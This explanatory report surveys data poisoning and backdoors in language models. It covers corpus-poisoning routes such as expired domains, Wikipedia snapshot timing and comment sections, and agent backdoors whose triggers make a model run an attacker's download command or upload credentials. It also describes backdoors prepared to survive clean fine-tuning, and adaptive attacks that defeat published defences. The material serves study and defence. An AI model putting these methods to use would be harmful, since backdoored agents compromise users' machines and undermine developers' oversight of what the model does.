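# Data poisoning, backdoors and unlearning in language models when attackers adapt

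## Poisoning, backdoors, unlearning and attackers who adapt

A language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, most of it by people its developers don't know. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in that training data to change how the model behaves. Some attackers only want to make the model worse, while others want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that ordinary testing tends to miss because it appears only under a certain condition. Developers who suspect poisoning can filter the data, scan the finished model for signs of a backdoor, or try to make the model unlearn what it has picked up. Researchers have published many such defences with good test results, but those results often don't hold up once the attacker knows how the defence works.

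### How developers make a model, and who can interfere

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text trillions of tokens long. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) may need 11 trillion tokens. No developer can read that much. A lot of it comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to get text into the training data. Some publishers of training sets distribute lists of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker who buys one of the listed domains controls what later downloaders receive from it.

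In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the outside attacker can only add documents to the corpus, and does not know the model's architecture, the rest of the data or the later training. That access can be enough to poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments in which about 250 documents were enough.

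Post-training then turns the raw text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that acts through tools such as a command line. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller set of example conversations with good answers. Developers often buy these examples from outside contractors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* points out that an adversary could infiltrate the contractors. Because the set is small, a person could look through it, but a handful of bad examples also makes up a large share of it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested one attack with 20 poisoned examples in a set of 440.

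In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer then either trains a separate reward model to predict these judgements or trains the language model directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimisation. The people who compare the answers can poison this data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors, reports that an attack on direct preference optimisation can require poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data.

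In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. Since nobody writes the target answers, an attacker has to tamper with the tasks or the scoring. One way is to poison the preference data used to train the reward model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes reward models that learn from poisoned comparisons to misjudge any answer containing a certain phrase, an error the language model then learns too.

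At release, some companies keep the model on their own servers and let customers fine-tune a copy through an interface, so customers can change the copy's parameters without seeing them. Others publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, which lets an attacker remove its safeguards. An attacker can also publish a corrupted model of their own and wait for others to build on it. NIST calls this model poisoning because the attacker controls the parameters and needs no access to anyone's data.

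### A backdoor in a recipe assistant

Suppose a company trains a recipe assistant on 100,000 questions and answers, and a prankster has slipped in 200 of their own. In each of the 200, the question mentions a copper teapot and the answer recommends cinnamon. After training, the assistant behaves normally until somebody mentions a copper teapot, and then it recommends cinnamon whatever the dish. The phrase "copper teapot" is the trigger, the input or circumstance that switches a backdoor on. Recommending cinnamon is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger switches on.

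To measure the backdoor, the company writes 1,000 new questions containing the phrase, and 940 of the answers mention cinnamon. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour, is 94%.

The 94% means little on its own. An assistant that puts cinnamon in every answer scores 100%, but it has no backdoor, and customers would quickly notice that it is broken. So the company also has to measure accuracy on clean inputs (how well the assistant answers when the phrase is absent) and how often cinnamon appears in those answers anyway, since some apple cakes call for it. Defenders need the same two measurements, because a repair that reduces the assistant to gibberish brings the ASR down to 0% but leaves the assistant useless.

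Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of a model with 4 billion parameters, then made it into a command-line agent using only clean data. Their payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from a server the attacker controls. The agent produced the payload on 92.7% of test prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Models with no poison never produced it, with or without the trigger. Average benchmark scores after pretraining were 58.5% for the poisoned models and 58.3% for the clean one, so a developer who looked only at capability tests would not have noticed the backdoor.

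Any ASR also depends on how many tries it allows. Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers per prompt and counted a success if any one of them contained the command, since a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work once. That is a reasonable way to count, but it is generous. If each try succeeded independently with a probability of only 8%, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

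$$1 - 0.92^{32} \approx 0.93.$$

A 93% under this rule and a 93% on single tries describe very different models.

The trigger still has to reach the model. In its account of attacks on classifiers, NIST treats backdoors as needing control over both the training data and the later input. The attack with the 92.7% ASR didn't require control over the input, because its trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which the victim's own request supplies in normal work. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads, the ASR fell to 10.5%.

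### What it means to unlearn

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, or no longer has certain knowledge. The precise definitions come from data deletion. The forget set $F$ is the part of the training set $D$ whose influence should be removed, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is the rest. The obvious way to remove the influence of $F$ is to train a new model from scratch on $R$, but this is usually too expensive for a large language model. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which the developer splits the data, trains a separate model on each part and uses the models together. To delete records, the developer then retrains only the models that saw them.

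Training involves chance, in the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the same data can yield many different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define success by comparing probability distributions. Write $P_R$ for the distribution of models that come from training on $R$, and $P'$ for the distribution of models that come out of the unlearning procedure. Exact unlearning requires, for every choice of $D$ and $F$,

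$$P' = P_R.$$

Approximate unlearning allows some distance between them, up to a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(P', P_R) \le \tau.$$

A common way to make "distance" precise comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record. It demands that for every set of outcomes $S$

$$P'(S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P_R(S) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad P_R(S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P'(S) + \delta.$$

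With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ close to zero, nobody could reliably tell from the model whether it had unlearned $F$ or had never seen it.

What people actually run on language models is looser. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual recipe, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; F) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; R).$$

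The forget term penalises the model for what it still shows of $F$, the retain term penalises it for getting worse at everything else, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The formula does not include the retrained model, and a model can score well by refusing to answer while the information remains in its parameters. Yoon and colleagues want researchers to stop calling such methods unlearning unless they test against a retrained model. Their objection is reasonable, but the broader usage is now established.

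The term "unlearning" is used for two different jobs. One is cleaning up after a poisoning. The poison consists of particular examples, so a true forget set exists, but finding it is hard. If the recipe company finds 160 of the 200 teapot examples and retrains without them, the other 40 are still in the retain set and may well plant the backdoor again. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, ran this experiment on image classifiers with 1% of the training data manipulated. Retraining from scratch did not remove the damage, even with 80% of the manipulated examples identified. Retraining is the gold standard for deletion only if the developer knows everything that must be removed.

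The other job is removing dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. A model can learn this from ordinary text, without anyone poisoning the data. Often no one can identify a forget set, because the knowledge is spread across many documents that are useful for other things. WMDP, a widely used benchmark, avoids this problem by testing models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and counting a lower score as success, which Yoon and colleagues would call suppression. Even for narrow requests, it is hard to identify the data to unlearn. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, started with requests to stop reproducing a given song or book and searched the training text for matching passages. Unlearning those passages did not selectively suppress the target.

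The two jobs also differ in when the adversary acts. A poisoner acts before training, while someone who wants to recover dangerous knowledge acts after release and can try a relearning attack, which trains the model further on a little data to restore what it lost.

### The enemy knows the system

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained it, so that only the key has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Machine learning researchers make the same assumption when they consider an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. A static attack is fixed before the defence exists, and testers reuse it unchanged.

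Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned an attack to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). The ASR went above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. One defence, Spotlighting, marks trusted text with special delimiters. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. These figures do not carry over to poisoning, because the attacks target a finished model at the moment of use, but the reason for distrusting static tests still applies.

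Kerckhoffs allowed the defender one secret, a key that was small and easy to change. A defence against poisoning can have a similar key, such as a random choice of which documents to inspect, made after the data has arrived. The attacker may know the method and the probability that a document is inspected, but not which documents will be chosen. A filter that works only while its method stays secret has no such key.

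### Who moves last

How much the attacker gains from knowing the defence depends on who can still change plans. Let $S(a,d)$ be the attacker's success, for example the ASR, when the attacker uses attack $a$ and the developer uses defence $d$. If the attacker commits first and the developer can see the attack and respond, the attacker's best result is

$$\max_{a} \min_{d} S(a,d).$$

If the developer commits first and the attacker responds, it is

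$$\min_{d} \max_{a} S(a,d).$$

The attacker never does worse by moving last. To see why, take any attack $a_0$ and any defence $d_0$. Then

$$\min_{d} S(a_0,d) \;\le\; S(a_0,d_0) \;\le\; \max_{a} S(a,d_0).$$

This holds for every pair, including the attack that makes the left side as large as possible and the defence that makes the right side as small as possible. So

$$\max_{a} \min_{d} S(a,d) \;\le\; \min_{d} \max_{a} S(a,d).$$

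The ASR can depend heavily on who commits first. Suppose the prankster can use either a rare word or an ordinary phrase as the trigger, and the recipe company can use only one filter, built for rare words or for phrases. A trigger gets a 10% ASR against the filter built for it and 90% against the other. If the prankster commits first, the company picks the matching filter and the ASR is 10%. If the company commits first, the prankster picks the trigger its filter wasn't built for and the ASR is 90%.

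Randomness can close the gap in theory. In *Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem*, Roth (2017) explains John von Neumann's 1928 result that the two values are equal when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss and both sides can choose at random. If the company tosses a coin to pick its filter, the prankster gets 50% with either trigger, even knowing about the coin. But the prankster must not see how the coin landed. A developer who publishes a model's parameters reveals the result of the toss, since attackers can study the model it produced.

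The theorem also needs strictly opposed goals, and poisoning usually lacks them. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds, each with a goal of their own:

$$\max_{D_p} \mathcal{L}(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p, w).$$

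The attacker picks the poison $D_p$ to maximise the model's error on separate validation data $D_v$. The developer picks the parameters $w$ that best fit all the training data, both the clean part $D_{tr}$ and the poison. The developer is not trying to minimise the attacker's success and may not know there is an attacker. Lu and colleagues also consider a developer who moves first, and report that the order of moves significantly affects the results.

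In practice, the order of moves depends on who can still change something. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines poisoning by people who subtly alter their photos before posting them, so that face-recognition models trained on the photos will fail. Once a company has copied a photo, the person who posted it can no longer change the alteration in that copy, which has to work against every model anyone trains on it later. Fawkes, a tool for altering photos released in July 2020, failed against a recognition model from March 2021, and a company could have switched to that model without knowing Fawkes existed. In attacks on a finished model, the order is reversed because the developer has already committed to the model and the attacker can keep trying.

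A developer facing poisoned web text also moves after the attacker, but the advantage is limited. A face-recognition company can get the altering tool and use it to make practice examples, whereas a language-model developer may not know the trigger, the payload, or whether an attack has happened. Moving last guarantees the developer the value $\max_a \min_d S(a,d)$ only if they can see the attack.

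| Setting | Who moves last | What limits the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining poisoning | The developer, since the attacker cannot change text that a crawler has already copied | The developer does not know which documents are poison |
| Dataset filtering | The attacker, if the filter is known and stays the same; the developer, if a new filter goes over old data | The attacker may not know which filter will run |
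| Model scanning | The attacker, who can test a model against a public scanner before uploading it | Defenders can scan old uploads again with a new tool |
| Open-weight unlearning | The attacker, who has the parameters and unlimited time | Only the cost of data and computing: the developer cannot recall the copies |

With filtering, whether the attacker or the developer moves last depends on how the developer handles its data. A company that runs the same published filter on every new batch lets the attacker move last each time. It can move last itself by keeping the old batches and filtering them again when a better filter appears, but only for models it has yet to train.

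## Poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus

### How outsiders get text into a corpus

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could change some of a model's training data, which poisoning researchers had long assumed was possible. The first is to buy expired domains that appear in datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for $60. The researchers bought a few such domains, answered every request with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

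The other way is to edit Wikipedia just before it is copied. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but dataset builders use snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month, and a bad edit captured in a snapshot stays there even after the live article is fixed. The snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out when to edit each one. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits and reversions, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia, with a median of 8.2% for the other languages they checked. The estimate leaves out the edit limits and bans that real attackers would face.

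Publishing a cryptographic hash of each file is a good remedy for the expired domains. The hash is a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, and six of the datasets now include them. Knowing about this check doesn't help an attacker, because nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash. But the check also rejects files with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million still matched. Hashes also can't protect ordinary web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare against.

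Most pretraining text comes from such crawls, especially Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined whether attackers could poison this text through comment sections. They multiplied three estimates: the share of pages with comments (3.4%), the share of comments that survive text extraction (71.9%), and the share of those pages that pass the filters of an openly documented corpus (5.5%).

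$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker who tried pages at random would therefore succeed on about 0.13% of them. The simulation used archived pages, so this estimate doesn't account for spam protection on live sites. The researchers also ruled out advertisements because their text doesn't appear in the pages the crawler stores.

### Public campaigns

Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain trick and found none. Since then, some people have openly started trying to poison web data. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect text meant to damage the companies' models. Five people run it, some of them employees of major American AI companies, according to Red Hot Cyber's summary of a report in The Register. The text probably includes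 code with subtle errors. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for forum software, adds links to such text and hides the links from human visitors. It also adds the standard notice that crawlers should stay away from those pages, so the poison should reach only crawlers that ignore the notice.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers by August 2026, and that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a page that the software has just fetched, so this incident is not evidence of poisoned training data. It is unknown whether any of these campaigns has affected a trained model.

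The 250-document finding encouraged Poison Fountain's supporters, but it supports their plan less than they seem to think. The documents taught the models one response to one trigger and left them otherwise normal, whereas the campaigners want to make models worse at everything.

### 250 documents at every model size

The finding comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text.

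The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers tested for the backdoor by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

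The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison's share of its corpus was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training corpus. If the attack had needed that share at every model size, the attacker would have had to place about 5,400 documents in the largest corpus instead of 250.

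Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, with poison making up 0.1% to 5% of the added data. The number of poisoned examples the model had seen predicted the ASR well, while their share of the data hardly mattered. In fine-tuning, the researchers raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and needed roughly the same number of poisoned ones. In a curve fitted to those results, the required number grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is almost constant for practical purposes.

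### What survives post-training

The 250-document experiment stopped at pretraining, but nobody deploys a model without further training. There was also a small test of post-training on the German backdoor, using examples in which the model answers German questions in English. This brought the attack success rate close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But those examples train directly against the payload, and a developer who doesn't know the payload can't choose examples so well.

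Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested ordinary post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation with clean data. Three of their four attacks left a measurable effect:

- Gibberish after a trigger survived best, on up to 100% of prompts.
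- A second trigger made models repeat their own prompt, which could expose a company's confidential instructions.
- Poison with no trigger made models favour one product over another, or believe a false fact.

Safety training defeated the fourth attack, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The trigger still changed those models' output, often making it incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn the full pattern. Sleeper Agents, a 2024 experiment, had found backdoors that survived safety training, but its researchers planted them by fine-tuning.

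The gibberish attack still worked when Zhang and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.001% of the corpus. That is a million tokens, a little over twice as many as the 250 documents contained.

### A backdoor that runs a command

An agent that runs an attacker's command can give the attacker control of the user's whole machine, which is more serious than the nuisance of gibberish output. Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could produce such an agent. They trained three models with the Qwen3 architecture, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text with 0.1% poison mixed in. The payload was the download-and-run command described earlier.

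They compared the rare-string and file-path triggers, and two ways of writing the poison, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations were imitation chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated the link between trigger and payload as fact. A language model wrote both kinds, across thousands of topics and dozens of styles. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, there were roughly 500,000 declaration documents.

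Post-training used only clean data. It began with supervised fine-tuning on about 130,000 examples of command-line work and general conversation, plus 15,000 safety examples. This was followed by direct preference optimisation on about 9,400 pairs of answers, then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that software could check. The table gives the ASR for declarations, averaged over three training runs. All columns except the last use Pass@32, which counts an attack as successful if any of 32 tries succeeds.

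| Trigger | Parameters | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Single try, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
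| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean fine-tuning raised the ASR in every row. A freshly pretrained model can't reliably follow the chat format, so it rarely answers a request with any command, and fine-tuning teaches it to produce them. A developer who tested for the backdoor right after pretraining could easily have missed it. The later stages barely changed the ASR.

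Individual runs varied a lot around the averages. The three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. The 4-billion-parameter runs were closer together, between 87.9% and 96.7%.

Demonstrations did far worse than declarations, reaching only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string in the largest model. This is a problem for filtering because declarations are harder to spot than chat transcripts. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit from demonstrations, which clean conversations can overwrite, but learns a supposed fact from declarations, which nothing in post-training contradicts. The model also generalized to new paths, with an ASR after fine-tuning of 92.0% on paths it had never seen and 92.2% on paths from the poison.

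The controls mentioned earlier link the behaviour to the poison and the trigger. When Hu and colleagues replaced only the trigger in the rare-string prompts with a harmless identifier, the models almost never produced the payload. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on a separate set of ordinary command-line requests.

### One try or 32

The earlier calculation, in which an 8% chance per try became about 93% over 32 tries, treated all prompts as equally vulnerable. Real prompts differ. Write $p_i$ for the chance that a single try on prompt $i$ produces the payload. Over $N$ prompts and $k$ tries each,

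$$\text{Pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

For a given average success rate per try, Pass@k is highest when the backdoor works equally often on every prompt, because extra tries help less on prompts where it already works often. The gap between that maximum and the measured Pass@k shows how unevenly the backdoor works across prompts.

With the file-path trigger, the largest model produced the payload on 50.9% of single tries. If every prompt had that chance, Pass@32 would be practically 100%, but it was 92.7%, so about 7% of prompts never set off the backdoor in 32 tries. Success with the rare-string trigger varied much more between prompts. One of the three 4-billion-parameter models produced the payload on 3.96% of single tries, which would give a Pass@32 of about 73% if all prompts were equally likely to work. The measured figure was 20.0%, so four-fifths of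 the prompts never worked in 32 tries, and the rest worked on about one try in five.

About half of requests with the trigger in a file path produced the attacker's command on a single try, which is alarming enough for a company whose own paths contain the trigger. For the rare string, the 1.8% average would understate the risk from an attacker who learned which surroundings make it work.

### Count or share

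The feasibility of poisoning a corpus depends heavily on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 4% of comments on pages that accept them would end up in the corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to post roughly 6,300 comments to place 250 documents. To fill 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token corpus with documents as short as those of Hu and colleagues, about 200 tokens each, the attacker would need around 55 million documents and 1.4 billion comments. A spammer could post 6,300 comments, but filling 0.1% of the corpus through comments looks out of reach.

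Even the smaller figure is probably too optimistic for the attacker. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain perhaps 12,000 tokens, while the 250 documents that worked contained 420,000.

For gibberish and language switching, the evidence suggests that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the corpus. Graf and colleagues provide some indirect support. They poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with text that favours one company over a rival. Larger models had larger corpora, but the poisoned share stayed fixed. At a share of 0.001%, the shift in the pretrained model's preferences grew from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which had seen about 20 times as much poison. Model size grew too, so the larger shift may not be due to the extra poison.

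The command backdoor needs much more poison. In further runs by Hu and colleagues, 250 documents gave an ASR of 0% after post-training at all three model sizes. With the rare string in the largest model, cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% of the corpus reduced Pass@32 from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, Pass@32 was 1.4%. The apparent rise is probably noise, because it amounts to 14 successes instead of 8 on about 1,000 prompts, with one training run at each rate. The single-try success rate at 0.0005% was 0.07%, which is too low for almost any attacker.

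Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the corpus explains the results of the remaining runs. All three used 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, and each model trained on a corpus suited to its size. Pass@32 was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion, while the poisoned share fell steadily from 0.07% to 0.01%. Chance may account for much of this pattern, since there was only one run per size and results differed widely between runs elsewhere.

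The number of poisoned documents probably matters most for simple payloads, and the number required probably rises with the difficulty of the behaviour and the amount of later training it has to survive. Nobody has measured how it rises. The number is also not what matters for every attack, since the success of Phantom Transfer, an attack on fine-tuning data, depends on the share of the data that is poisoned.

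### Larger models

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same amounts of text and poison, but the attack success rate with the file-path trigger still rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. They suspect that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. Larger models also learn more from each example, which would help explain why 250 documents were enough even when the clean text grew more than twentyfold.

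Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. Graf and colleagues found that the smallest model kept about 40% of the poison's effect after supervised fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15% despite training on more poison. That effect was a slight preference for one company, which may be easier to remove than a link between a specific trigger and a specific command. Their largest model was also smaller than Hu and colleagues' middle one. Size seems to make some backdoors more durable, but these results don't support a general rule about poisoning.

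Frontier models are orders of magnitude larger than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, and the trend in their results gives some reason for concern, but that trend is based on only three model sizes spanning a factor of seven. The 13-billion-parameter result covers only gibberish, without post-training. Commercial developers also often add a stage of high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how that affects poisoning. The experiments on small models show that a command backdoor can survive every standard stage of training without lowering benchmark scores, but we can't use them to predict the ASR in a frontier model or how many documents an attack would need.

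Zhang and colleagues propose that a developer plant a few harmless backdoors in a large pretraining run, at different doses, and check which ones remain at the end.

### No defence to adapt to

None of the attackers in these training experiments adapted to a defence. The researchers put the poison straight into the training text, without filtering the text or scanning the finished model, so a determined attacker could achieve higher success rates than these experiments did. But a real data pipeline would remove some of the poison, by accident or design, which could lower the rates. A filter that rejects text with high perplexity might catch the gibberish documents. Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite web text, which some developers do to improve its quality, removed the signal of gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. Declarations read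 much more like claims than like gibberish, so they might also survive rewriting, but nobody has tested this.

An attacker who expected a filter could also keep the payload out of the corpus. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) made models learn secret responses to secret prompts when neither appeared in the training text. The poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and a filter that searched for the secret response would have found nothing to remove. The method was meant to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it.

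Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's commands before they run a more promising defence. Their payload would be easy to catch because it is always the same recognisable command. An attacker who knew about the check would want a less obvious payload, such as a subtle flaw in code that the agent writes. It is still unknown whether pretraining poison can plant that kind of payload as durably.

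## Backdoored models that developers download and train further

Many companies that want their own model start from one that somebody else trained. Cursor, which makes coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Cursor added more pretraining, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. Nobody has suggested that anything is wrong with Kimi K2.5, but a company that works this way has to trust the supplier of the starting model.

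An attacker who supplies the model that developers download has far more control than one who plants web pages. The outsider in the experiments of Hu and colleagues added 0.1% of the pretraining text and controlled nothing else. A model's publisher chooses all the training data and the training method, can measure the ASR before release, and can discard runs that went badly. Someone who supplies only a post-training dataset has an intermediate level of control, because they write the examples but the developer can inspect them first and decides how to train on them.

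After releasing a model, the publisher can't control who downloads it, what software it runs in, or how developers train it further.

### Why further training was supposed to help

Neural networks tend to forget behaviour that later training doesn't exercise, so it seemed reasonable to expect fine-tuning on clean data to erase a backdoor. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) proposed fine-tuning on a small clean dataset as a defence. Zhan and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper titled *Fine-tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. This defence is attractive because developers don't need to know the trigger and would probably fine-tune the model anyway.

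Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. It did so in *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), which built speech models that misbehave when the input is one particular person's voice.

But clean data rarely contain the trigger, so no example corrects the model's response to it, and any forgetting is a side effect. Zhan and colleagues use a standard approximation to show what the side effect depends on. Let $B(\theta)$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when a model with parameters $\theta$ readily produces the payload after the trigger. Let $b$ be its gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $c$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. One step of clean training with step size $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss by roughly

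$$\Delta B \approx -\eta\,(b \cdot c).$$

If the product $b \cdot c$ is negative, the loss rises and the clean step weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the backdoor does not change, and if it is positive, the clean step strengthens the backdoor. The product need not be negative, and the attacker picks the $\theta$ at which the developer starts. The formula covers only one small step, and fine-tuning takes thousands, so experiments are needed to test whether fine-tuning weakens the backdoor.

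### What survived in software-engineering agents

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in agents that fix bugs by reading files, editing them and running commands. The trigger was a particular code comment, which an attacker could place in a repository the agent might open. The payload was a command that uploads a file of credentials to the attacker's server. They fine-tuned on 2,345 pairs of examples, each pair showing the same situation with and without the trigger.

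Next, they trained the backdoored model further, as an unsuspecting developer would. They first ran 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 clean recordings of agents solving problems. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks, rewarding the model for resolving the issue or getting close to the known solution. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do and which agent software it would use, but had no access to the developer's data.

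Before this training, the ordinary backdoor worked on 100% of test cases at all three model sizes. The table shows the ASR afterwards, on 100 cases with one try each. In the "prepared" rows, the attacker had trained the model further before release to make the backdoor last.

| Parameters | Backdoor | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
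| 3 billion | Prepared | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Prepared | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Prepared | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. The reinforcement learning had much less opportunity to change the model, because it used a learning rate at least a hundred times lower and a twentieth as many steps.

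Other experiments support the same conclusion, however. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025) also studied corrupted base models that developers then train on clean data. It evaluated agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, and τ-bench, which tests tool use in conversations with customers. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, reinforcement learning that rewarded success improved the agents' performance but left the ASR essentially unchanged. Boisvert's team concluded in ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* that adversaries can easily plant such backdoors in agents.

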